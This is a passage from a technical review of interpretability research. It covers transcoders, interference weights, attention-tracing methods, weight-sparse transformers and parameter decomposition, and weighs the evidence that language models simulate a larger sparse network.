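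The two starting points produced quite different dictionaries that performed similarly. With 32 active features per token, the transcoder that started from neurons left slightly more of the variance unexplained (20.9% against 19.5%) but had a lower KL divergence (1.16 against 1.29). Reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence of which dictionary is closer to the model's own computation.

### What single neurons miss

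Transcoders find some patterns that neurons do not represent cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security". For each phrase, they chose the transcoder feature and the neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best predicted it. They then checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that activated each unit most strongly. It did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons.

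A classifier that used eight neurons could still tell real examples of the phrase from similar text almost perfectly, although no neuron responded mainly to the phrase. Superposition would produce this pattern, but it could also appear if the phrase were merely readable from the neurons and the model didn't use it, like the unused combinations in Newgas's toy model.

The training method also affects whether transcoders find the phrases. On Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder passed the check for 2.6% of phrases. The pass rate was 21.7% for a version trained so that smaller subsets of its features could also reconstruct the output.

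A feature for "red" is the clearest example of one unit shared among several neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for red, three relevant neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colors in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red" and "teddy". None of these neurons means just "red", but a TopK transcoder had features that did.

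The decoder of one of these features is close to a weighted sum of four neurons:

0.68 × (red or transparent) + 0.38 × (color) + 0.15 × (rid, rig or rip) + 0.09 × (R)

The sum has a similarity of 0.85 with the feature's decoder, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The color neuron helps distinguish "red" from "transparent". Similarly, a unit in the Universal-AND toy draws on several neurons that each serve other units too. But this is one case, and a different transcoder for the same layer had only features that copied the individual neurons.

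Neurons also appear to have less consistent meanings when researchers look beyond their strongest activations. In one test, a language model saw ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and had to decide which unit a new excerpt activated. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range. Even the 4,096 strongest activations of the "red or transparent" neuron fall into separate groups, such as redness, transparency, visibility and redirection. Arguments that neurons are clear enough to use as units therefore apply mainly to their strongest activations.

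The neuron view has weaker support in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features account for 22% of feature activations in the first half of the model and 53% in the second. In attribution graphs, they make up at most a third of the features in the early layers of every transcoder tested, and at least 40% in the late layers of all but one. Early layers may rely more on superposition, which would fit the bigram results. However, one of the smaller Qwen transcoders has a larger share of neuron features in its first half than in its second.

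### Little wider structure, or training that misses it

These results may mean that a layer contains little wider structure for a transcoder to find. In late layers, the larger network would then be hardly wider than the MLP, apart from counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. This would explain why neuron features are so active, match the layer's Jacobian and recur, and why sparsified neurons predict so well.

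The alternative is that the structure exists but current training usually misses it. Korznikov and colleagues showed that this can happen by generating data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave SAEs the right number of features and the right sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the TopK SAE recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most common ones.

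Twenty active features are very crowded in 100 dimensions. Language models have thousands of dimensions, so their features may be easier to recover. The researchers did not test transcoders.

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar test with a real layer. They trained new MLPs to imitate an MLP from Gemma 3 4B, using the same architecture, between 1,280 and 10,240 neurons, and no sparsity requirement. The largest had as many neurons as the original, so an exact copy was possible, but only 72.6% of the original neurons had a close match in it.

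The smaller MLPs are directly relevant to the hypothesis because each is a narrow network imitating a wider one. The smallest, an eighth of the original width, still explained about 85% of the variance in the outputs, although fewer than 1% of the original neurons had a close match in it. In an MLP a quarter of the original width, some unmatched neurons still left a clear trace. For example, one original neuron responded to opening parentheses. No neuron in the smaller MLP had closely matching weights. One responded to opening parentheses before citations, but it wrote in a different direction. The neurons that contributed most to reproducing the original neuron's effect on the output responded to dashes, commas and digits. Someone who had only the smaller network would learn little about the wider one by looking at neurons one at a time.

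The success of neuron features is therefore good evidence about what the strongest activations in late layers do, but weak evidence that nothing wider exists. The failure of other features to recur is also weak evidence, because it depends heavily on the training method. The evidence for wider structure is no more conclusive, since it consists of phrases that the model may not use, a few features for "red", and the 54,000 or more JumpReLU features that nobody has explained. The most direct way to decide between the two interpretations would be to suppress those JumpReLU features in the original model. If this had specific effects that suppressing single neurons did not, the features would be good candidates for units of the larger network. If it had no such effects, even features that recur could be products of the training method.

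## Whether the connections are sparse, and what attention leaves out

A transcoder could recover every unit of the larger sparse network and still be a poor copy if it connected them wrongly. The fifth prediction was that the copy's connections would be sparse, which would let people read its circuits from the weights alone. Attribution graphs can't test this prediction, because each graph covers only the features active on one prompt.

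### Why every feature connects to every other

Part of the virtual weight between a CLT feature s and a later feature t is the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues study this part on its own:

V(s→t) = (sum of the decoder vectors of s, from its own layer to the last layer before t) · (encoder vector of t)

Virtual weights in this narrower sense leave out the effects that pass through attention heads.

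Hardly any virtual weight is exactly zero, because all the features share one residual stream. Suppose the stream has 2,048 dimensions. Two unrelated directions then typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, and among a million unrelated directions, the one closest to a given feature would have a similarity of about 0.11. If a real connection learned in training had a similarity of 0.08, roughly 150 of those million directions would have a higher similarity by chance. A CLT with 10 million features has nearly 50 trillion pairs that could have such chance similarities.

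These accidental connections are called interference weights. Ameisen and colleagues found likely examples when they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. The list included a feature for "ultimate frisbee", but many of the other features had no clear relation to games.

### Large weights that go unused

To see how common this is, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from the CLT for their 18-layer model and used about 150 million tokens of text to check which connected features were ever active together. Most of the smallest weights joined features that were never active together, as did a significant share of the largest positive weights, even among the top one in a million.

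Two unrelated rare features would almost never be active on the same token by chance. If each is active on one token in 100,000, about average for the largest CLT, we would expect only 0.015 joint activations in 150 million tokens. But a large positive weight from one feature to the other should make the second more likely to be active whenever the first is. If the second is never active on the roughly 1,500 tokens where the first is, the weight probably has little effect on ordinary text.

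The researchers call the result suggestive, since their sample may have missed the few tokens where a connection matters. The check also doesn't work for negative weights, because a strong negative weight may be the reason two features are never active together.

Discarding the small weights would not solve the problem. Olah and colleagues trained a toy network to carry out a random set of connections among 128 features squeezed into 16 dimensions, and the real weights overlapped in size with the interference weights. The setup stopped behaving realistically when they trained it to convergence. To identify interference more strictly, they suggest either comparing each weight with the value it would have if the features were not compressed, or removing the weight to see whether the loss rises. Both methods require far too much computation for trillions of weights.

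### Correcting for co-activation

A cheaper method is to reduce the weights between features that are rarely active together. Ameisen and colleagues call their version target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) × E[a(s) a(t)] / E[a(t)]

Here a(s) and a(t) are the activations of the two features, and E is an average over many tokens. The fraction is the average activation of s while t is active, with more weight on tokens where t is strongly active.

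Suppose t is active on 10 of 1,000 tokens, each time with a strength of 2. The table shows four invented features that connect to t.

| Source feature | Virtual weight | When it is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a real input | 0.2 | Strength 1, on 8 of t's 10 tokens | 0.16 |
| B, an accident | 0.5 | Strength 3, never with t | 0 |
| C, a suppressor | −0.6 | Strength 3, where t would otherwise be active | 0 |
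| D, always on | 0.02 | Strength 10, on every token | 0.20 |

As intended, the correction reduces B's score to zero, even though B has a larger virtual weight than A. The game feature's list also made much more sense after the correction.

C shows why TWERA misses inhibition. C keeps t inactive, so the two are never active together and C gets the same score as an accidental connection. The more effectively a feature suppresses its target, the harder it is to detect with TWERA. Ameisen and colleagues found an inhibitory circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. That suppression may explain cases where the model invents facts about someone it doesn't know.

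D shows a different problem. It has a tiny connection but the highest score, because it is always active. The researchers saw many very small virtual weights with high TWERA values, so the method changes which connections look important as well as removing interference.

### Counting the useful connections in a tiny model

In a small enough model, researchers can directly measure what individual weights do. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrites a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. It calls a weight helpful if removing it raises the loss and harmful if removing it lowers the loss.

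The largest weight from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Since it runs directly from a token to the output, it can't be a transcoder error. This is strong evidence that interference weights exist in a trained language model, though the model is very small.

The researchers then ranked the weights by how much each changed the output probabilities, and removed those with the least effect first. Removing 70% raised the loss by 0.01, which corresponds to lowering the probability of the correct token by about 1% of its value. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07. Keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, badly damaged the predictions.

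Many of the remaining weights were useful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% would preserve 99%. Even 2.4% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the size of the original model.

The fifth prediction therefore fails for this set of units. Interference is real and much of it is easy to remove, but the remaining network is still dense. The researchers suspect the units are the problem. Suppose each of 1,000 nouns makes each of 1,000 verbs more likely. This takes a million connections if the units are tokens, but only 2,001 if there is one unit for nouns and another for verbs. A better set of units might make the network sparse, but nobody has yet found one for this model.

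### A readable circuit for addition

The best example of readable connections is two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. In the 18-layer model, about 2,900 features were prominent on these sums. Keeping only these features reduces the number of feature pairs from trillions to about 4 million and removes accidental connections to features unrelated to arithmetic.

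Another advantage of addition is that the researchers could plot each feature's activation on a grid of all 10,000 sums, which shows exactly what the feature does on this task. Most of the connections in Haiku made sense given these plots. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8.

The sum 36 + 59 shows how the parts fit together:

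1. Features on the two numbers represent their last digits, their exact values and their rough sizes.
2. In the ones-digit path, a lookup feature detects a number ending in 6 together with one ending in 9. It activates features for a sum ending in 5.
3. In the magnitude path, other lookup features combine the rough sizes of the two numbers and activate features for a sum near 92.
4. The two paths meet. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, and the model answers 95.

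There is also a path of intermediate precision. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

The experiments described earlier, in which reversing the last-digit features changed the answer to 98 or 91, were part of a larger test of this circuit in Haiku itself.

| Features reversed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Last digit of either number | The ones-digit path weakens, and the "near 92" features barely change |
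| Rough size of either number | The magnitude path weakens, and the ones-digit path is unaffected |
| Lookup for 6 + 9 | The model spreads its answers over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ending in 95 | The model spreads its answers over a wider range |

A purely accidental set of connections would be unlikely to predict this separation between the paths.

The example is weaker evidence about the network as a whole. The researchers had to choose a narrow task before they could read the connections, and readable connections are not necessarily few. Most tasks also lack anything like the grid. When the researchers labeled addition features from ordinary text alone, they made many errors, such as mistaking the 6 + 9 lookup feature for a general "sum ends in 5" feature. They expect these errors to be worse for vaguer concepts, such as degrees of refusal.

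### What frozen attention hides

Virtual weights describe only what happens at one token position. In the addition circuit, attention must first bring information about both numbers to the position where the model answers. The replacement model reuses the original model's attention for this step, and attribution graphs show what information attention moved but not why.

This makes some graphs almost useless. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Models do this by induction, finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeating what followed it. The graph has an edge from "Sally" features to the output "Sally", which shows that the model copied the name, but not that it attended to "Sally" because the word came after "Aunt".

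The graph for a multiple-choice question leaves out even more. When Ameisen and colleagues asked in what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku chose B. The main path in the graph runs from a feature for text following "(B)" to the answer "B". The graph doesn't show the interesting part, how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because attention made the choice by selecting which option to copy from.

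### Tracing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. A head gives each earlier position a score, which determines how much it draws from that position. To compute the score, it multiplies the vector at the current position (the query side) by a fixed matrix W and then by the vector at the earlier position (the key side). If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

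score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢ · W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here i indexes the query-side features, j indexes the key-side features, and v is a feature's direction. If 100 features are active at each position, a single score has 10,000 such terms, but a few large ones are often enough to interpret it.

Researchers also need to know which heads carried a given edge. This is difficult with transcoders because information can pass through a chain of heads in successive layers. If each layer has 12 heads and a path can go through any one of them or stay in the residual stream, five layers allow 13⁵ paths, or about 370,000. Kamath and colleagues avoided these chains by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighboring layers.

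This choice makes the effects that pass through MLPs nonlinear, and keeping them linear was the main reason for using transcoders. The researchers had also tried two ways to keep transcoders. One used sparse features for the output of each attention layer. The other replaced attention with multitoken transcoders, whose features each use their own mixture of the existing heads' patterns, as an update in the Transformer Circuits Thread explains. In both cases, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the results.

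For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads combined a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as such a name by connecting first names to the titles before them. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of the important heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads, possibly because other heads compensated. When they froze the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

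In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to "correct answer" features, especially when the context called for choosing an option. Moving these features from option B to another option changed the model's answer. The researchers could not trace how the model computed that 1945 was correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

Some heads also seem to do more than fetch information. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they didn't match. Haiku apparently didn't work out the banana's color first and then compare it with "yellow". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

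This matters for the hypothesis because the heads compare features by multiplying them. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and applies a threshold, so checking every possible match between objects and colors would take many such features. A larger network that included attention's computation might therefore need a different kind of unit.

The method explains scores one position at a time, but positions compete for a head's attention, so researchers still have to look for important inhibition by hand. It also shows a head's role only on the prompt being studied, and Kamath and colleagues expect many heads to have other roles on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interactive tool for studying heads across a wide range of text.

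### Replacing heads with sparse units

Attention heads may be in superposition too, with one head doing several jobs and several heads sharing one job. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) to try to separate these jobs. Lorsa is the attention counterpart of an MLP transcoder. It replaces a layer's heads with thousands of simpler ones, only a few of which are active at each token.

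An ordinary head moves many numbers at once. A Lorsa head reads one number from each earlier position and writes in one direction:

z = Σⱼ Aⱼ (r · xⱼ)

output = z w

Here Aⱼ is the head's attention to position j, xⱼ is the vector there, r is the direction the head reads and w is the direction it writes. At each token, only the heads with the largest z contribute to the output. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000, of which 128 are active at a time. Training minimizes the difference between the new layer's outputs and the original's.

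About a quarter of the learned Lorsa heads were spread over several of the original attention heads, which supports the idea of superposition in attention. Automated descriptions of Lorsa heads were about as accurate as those of SAE features. Lorsa scored higher in six of 24 comparisons and lower in three, with no clear difference in the other 15.

Lorsa also adds to the account of addition. For 36 + 62, three heads in Llama 3.1 8B bring the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three more heads identify the second number in the same way. Different methods applied to different models thus found similar combinations of rough size and last digit.

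Lorsa is less successful at separating the reasons why heads attend where they do. Performance fell when He and colleagues simplified how each head computes its attention scores, so they kept the original complexity and made groups of heads share the computation. In Llama, Lorsa's 32,000 heads per layer have only 256 independent ways of computing these scores. The scores may depend on several features at once. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a method that allows for this by looking for small groups of directions, and it also measures how much of each score remains unexplained.

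Most Lorsa heads were inactive despite attempts to tune the training, so the number of heads is a poor measure of how many units the model has. Lorsa's errors tended to occur on the same tokens as those of SAEs trained on the same layer, and in similar directions. In early attempts, the researchers found no Lorsa heads that work together across layers as induction requires.

The Qwen3-1.7B graphs mentioned earlier come from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which also developed Lorsa. They combine Lorsa with transcoders to replace both the attention layers and the MLPs. The team calls this combination a complete replacement model, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. Of these constructions, it comes closest to being a candidate for the whole larger network. The first prediction is also harder for it to meet, because without corrections both parts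 of every layer would introduce errors. The CLT for the 18-layer model replaced only the MLPs and still failed to reproduce half of the selected top tokens.

Another option is to change the language model so that its attention is sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained GPT-2 further with a penalty on every connection between token positions, while keeping its loss near the original value. The loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50, although the model now used 0.22% of the possible connections. They trained CLTs on both versions and compared ten attribution graphs. The sparse version needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90% of the effect along a typical edge. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse version carried most of the effect from "large"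 to "small", compared with more than 40 in the original.

Attention can therefore be made sparse with little loss of performance, at least in GPT-2 and in a 7-billion-parameter model that gave similar results. But the extra training may have reorganized the computation, so the simpler graphs describe the model after that training and don't show that the original GPT-2 was a noisy version of it.

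## Building a sparse network by other means

Transcoders and SAEs share some assumptions, including that a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to detect a unit. If language models simulate a larger sparse network, researchers who start from other assumptions should find signs of it too. Some have trained sparse language models directly, while others have split an ordinary model's weights into parts that each matter on only a few inputs.

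### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which each neuron has only a few connections. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 ended up nonzero. They limited activations much less strictly, allowing one in four to be nonzero.

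Weight-sparse models therefore mainly test the fifth prediction, that the larger network's wiring is sparse, while CLTs test a different part of the hypothesis. A weight-sparse model has few connections and many active units, whereas a CLT has very few active units but a connection between nearly every pair of units.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, fixing every node outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

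The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections in total, so someone might be able to trace it without choosing the task in advance. A circuit for counting nested brackets is harder to trace because its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

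The bracket circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause errors. As predicted, the full model failed on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Sparse and dense models also agree on which tokens are hard to predict about as much as two dense models trained from different seeds do. These similarities are modest evidence that the two kinds of model work alike, since models trained on the same data might share weaknesses for other reasons.

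Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, in training and in use. This is partly because current chips multiply solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. When Gao and colleagues held a model's total size fixed, making it sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both, as we would expect if clean circuits need more room. But they could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

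Results from models trained from scratch show that a sparsely connected network can do some of what a dense one does, but not that the dense network is a compressed version of the sparse one.

### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to match a dense model they had already trained, connecting the two with what they call bridges. A bridge before every attention layer and every MLP translates between the two models' internal vectors. Its encoder f converts the dense model's vector into the sparse model's by applying a linear map and then keeping only the entries with the largest absolute values. Its decoder g is a linear map in the other direction.

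A bridge is like an SAE whose features are the channels of another working language model. An SAE feature only has to help rebuild a vector, but a channel in the sparse model also has to be useful to the next sparse layer.

Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the dense and sparse models' vectors at point i, and let y be the dense model's output. Sᵢ and Dᵢ stand for the rest of the sparse and dense models from that point on. Training adds these terms to the sparse model's ordinary next-token loss:

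translation loss = Σᵢ [NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)]

mixed-pass loss = Σᵢ [KL(y, Sᵢ(fᵢ(dᵢ))) + KL(y, Dᵢ(gᵢ(sᵢ)))]

NMSE is the normalized squared error, so the first loss measures how accurately the bridges translate in each direction. The second loss comes from runs that use both models. In half of them, the dense model runs up to point i, the encoder translates its vector, and the sparse model finishes. In the other half, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. The output should always match the dense model's own output.

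The two losses compensate for each other's weaknesses. The mixed runs would reveal small translation errors that matter to later layers. The translation loss discourages the sparse model from matching the final output while working quite differently inside.

Ideally, the models would be interchangeable layer by layer. A four-layer transformer has eight attention and MLP layers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to combine layers from the two models. Only 14 of these combinations switch models exactly once. Gao and colleagues approximated the full set by training on combinations with a single switch.

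This design is more demanding than a standard CLT in some ways. The sparse model replaces attention as well as the MLPs, and its training includes runs in which its own outputs feed later layers. But it could still skip steps, as a PLT could in the earlier Danish currency example.

Gao and colleagues tested bridges on one dense model with four layers, using two tasks and a separate sparse model for each. The test for closing strings went as follows:

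1. They pruned the sparse model to a circuit for the task and picked a channel that seemed to represent the type of quotation mark.
2. On a prompt with a double mark, they calculated how far the channel would have to move to look as it does for a single mark.
3. They used the bridge to translate that movement into a change in the dense model's vector.
4. They added the change to the dense model at various strengths, up to the full amount.

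Suppose the channel is 2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one, and one unit of it translates to (0.5, −0.25) in the dense model. To switch from double to single, the channel has to change by −4, so the dense vector has to change by (−2, 1).

The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the other task, the model should write a colon after "while True" but start a new line after "return True". Changing a channel for lines that begin with words such as "if" or "while" made the model more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

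These experiments show that some channels in the sparse model correspond to directions that the dense model uses. That is weak evidence for a larger sparse network, because a linear probe trained to recognize the type of quotation mark could probably find a direction with a similar effect. A bridged model also adds connections, which the experiments did not test. One could test them by using a connection in the sparse model to predict how a change at one layer of the dense model will alter a later layer. It would also help to know how well a sparse model can match a dense one with random weights, since training will always find the best fit it can.

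Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. To save computation, they suggest training bridged models only on text relevant to one important behavior, such as refusal or deception. They also suggest using bridges to study interference by comparing the connections in a sparse model with those in its dense partner.

### Whether the pruned circuits are faithful

A researcher in Anthropic's fellowship program later replicated the main result using models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, but on a third task only some of the sparse models did. The researcher also found several signs that the circuits don't show how the full model works.

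One test used a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten nodes. If deleting nodes can make a model do something it never learned, finding a small circuit that performs a task is weak evidence that the model uses that circuit.

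Other tests compared the pruned model with the original. In one circuit, an attention head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every word. It still worked because the remaining nodes carried information only from names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the pruned one.

The most informative test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could get the answer from the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender, and the full model got 81% of those cases right. The researcher repeated the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many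 of the resulting circuits gave the right answer a probability near zero when the genders matched, which shows that they used the second method.

The replication set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the simple pronoun task. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail stricter tests. They had also shown that deleting a circuit from the full model badly damages its performance, so the nodes matter there, but they could still play a different role than in the isolated circuit.

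In a reply, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition reported the same problem. A search that can delete any nodes can find deletions whose effects cancel, and so produce almost any answer. The suggested remedy is to delete random or deliberately damaging selections of the nodes outside the circuit, and to accept the circuit only if it still works.

The criticism applies to pruning, so the sparse models could still be easier to understand. It also does not affect the steering results from the bridges, because Gao and colleagues measured those effects in the unpruned dense model.

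In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid pruning by studying one weight at a time. They removed a weight, found the tokens where this changed the model's predictions most, and asked a language model to write a short program describing when the weight matters. The program passed if restoring the weight only where the program applied recovered at least 75% of the effect of removing it, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the program applied to no more than half of all tokens.

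On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models reliably passed, as did 9.6% of those from a sparse model trained on stories. Among dense models, the rate was 1.5% for one with the same architecture as the story model and 0.4% for Pythia-70M. Sparse training therefore makes single connections easier to understand, but most nonzero weights still lack a simple description. The test also covers when a weight matters but doesn't cover what it does.

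### A language model whose units are known

The sparse model in *Sparse Transformer* lets researchers check transcoders against the right answer. It has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight strongest are active on each token. Automated descriptions of its neurons predicted their activity with an accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with about the same loss and 0.5 for guessing.

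A transcoder matched this model's known output vectors better than an SAE did. The researchers trained both on the middle layer, with the correct numbers of total and active features. For each neuron, they found the learned feature whose output vector was closest to the neuron's true output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE's decoder. Unrelated directions in the model's 256 dimensions would score about 0.23.

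The transcoder still did better than the SAE when the researchers changed the number of active features or the rule for choosing them. With four active features instead of eight, the transcoder scored 0.661 and the SAE scored 0.378. So when a sparse network exists, a transcoder gets closer to it than an SAE does, even if the transcoder's settings are slightly wrong.

It still doesn't get very close. A cosine similarity of 0.709 means an angle of 45 degrees. The input vectors, which determine when a neuron is active, matched less well, with an average of 0.564. Yet the transcoder's normalized error was only about 1%. A perfect copy was possible, since the layer and the transcoder have the same form, but training found something that worked almost as well with noticeably different units. (The averages could also combine neurons that it recovered well with others that it missed.)

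The earlier tests of whether features recur usually required a similarity of 0.7 for both the input and output vectors, so a feature that matched its true neuron only as well as the average here would fail them. Transcoders for ordinary models often leave 20–30% of the variance unexplained. If training recovers known units this roughly even with an error of 1%, the failure of an ordinary model's features to recur is weak evidence that the model has no true units.

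The positive result carries over less easily to an ordinary MLP, where superposition should make the units harder to find than in this model, which has a separate neuron for every unit.

The dense layer that imitates the sparse one has an eighth as many neurons and more closely resembles an ordinary MLP. When a sparse neuron was active, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the dense layer's activity. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron helped imitate four unrelated sparse neurons, including one that promotes words for body parts and another that promotes expressions of time.

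The dense neurons' weights also reflected this sharing. The researchers predicted each neuron's weights by averaging those of the sparse neurons it served, weighted by its influence on each. The predictions had a typical cosine similarity of 0.60 with the actual weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the data. Under Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis, a real MLP should look like this, although it has no sparse network to copy.

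The researchers trained transcoders on the sparse layer, where the units were already separate. Training one on the dense imitation would be a better test. If that transcoder recovered the original 8,192 neurons, we would have direct evidence that transcoders can undo this kind of compression.

### Splitting the model's own weights

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into parts, instead of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) says these parts should add up to the original weights, each part should be simple, and the model should need as few of them as possible on any input. An earlier method selected a fixed number of the most influential parts for each input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the newer method learns to estimate which parts matter and uses simpler parts.

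Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a whole language model. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece, or subcomponent, outputs u scaled by how far its input extends along v. It resembles a transcoder feature but has no threshold of its own. The model's original neurons still apply their nonlinear function to the subcomponents' combined output.

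A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's output should stay the same when the unimportant ones are partly or completely removed, in any combination. Training tests this with random combinations and with combinations chosen to change the output the most.

The requirement rules out some misleading solutions. Suppose one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant under a simpler test. But removing either one alone changes the output by 3, so this method has to count them as important.

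It also discourages false features like those in the earlier colored-shapes example, where the sparsity penalty favored one feature for each combination. If a decomposition had a piece for red circles, that piece would also respond to the red in a red triangle. Turning it on would add part of a circle to the output, even though the piece was supposed to be irrelevant to a red triangle.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, including its attention layers. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, about 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token.

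| Subcomponents switched on | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All of them | 2.72 |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 |
| Important ones only, depending on the cutoff | 2.94–3.02 |

The sparse version's loss of 2.94 is about what the original model had reached after 12% of its training, so, like CLTs, it predicts text noticeably worse than the model it describes. It is also vulnerable to harmful combinations of the supposedly unimportant parts. After 20 steps of searching for one, the KL divergence from the original was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should be completely robust, but they acknowledge that theirs is not at all robust to the longer searches.

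They also compared the method with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs. At a given level of sparsity, the subcomponents raised the loss less than PLTs or CLTs did, on all three measures of sparsity. But this comparison favored the subcomponents because they were trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer. When the training goals were the same, the subcomponents no longer did clearly better.

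The model's prediction of ">" after "< u , v" supports the criticism of pruning. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed everything outside the circuit, they found a graph of 14 subcomponents that made the right prediction. The same graph failed completely when they switched on harmful combinations of the other parts. Using those combinations during pruning gave a much larger graph. A similar graph, for predicting ">" after "u", had 162 subcomponents.

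### How many parts there are

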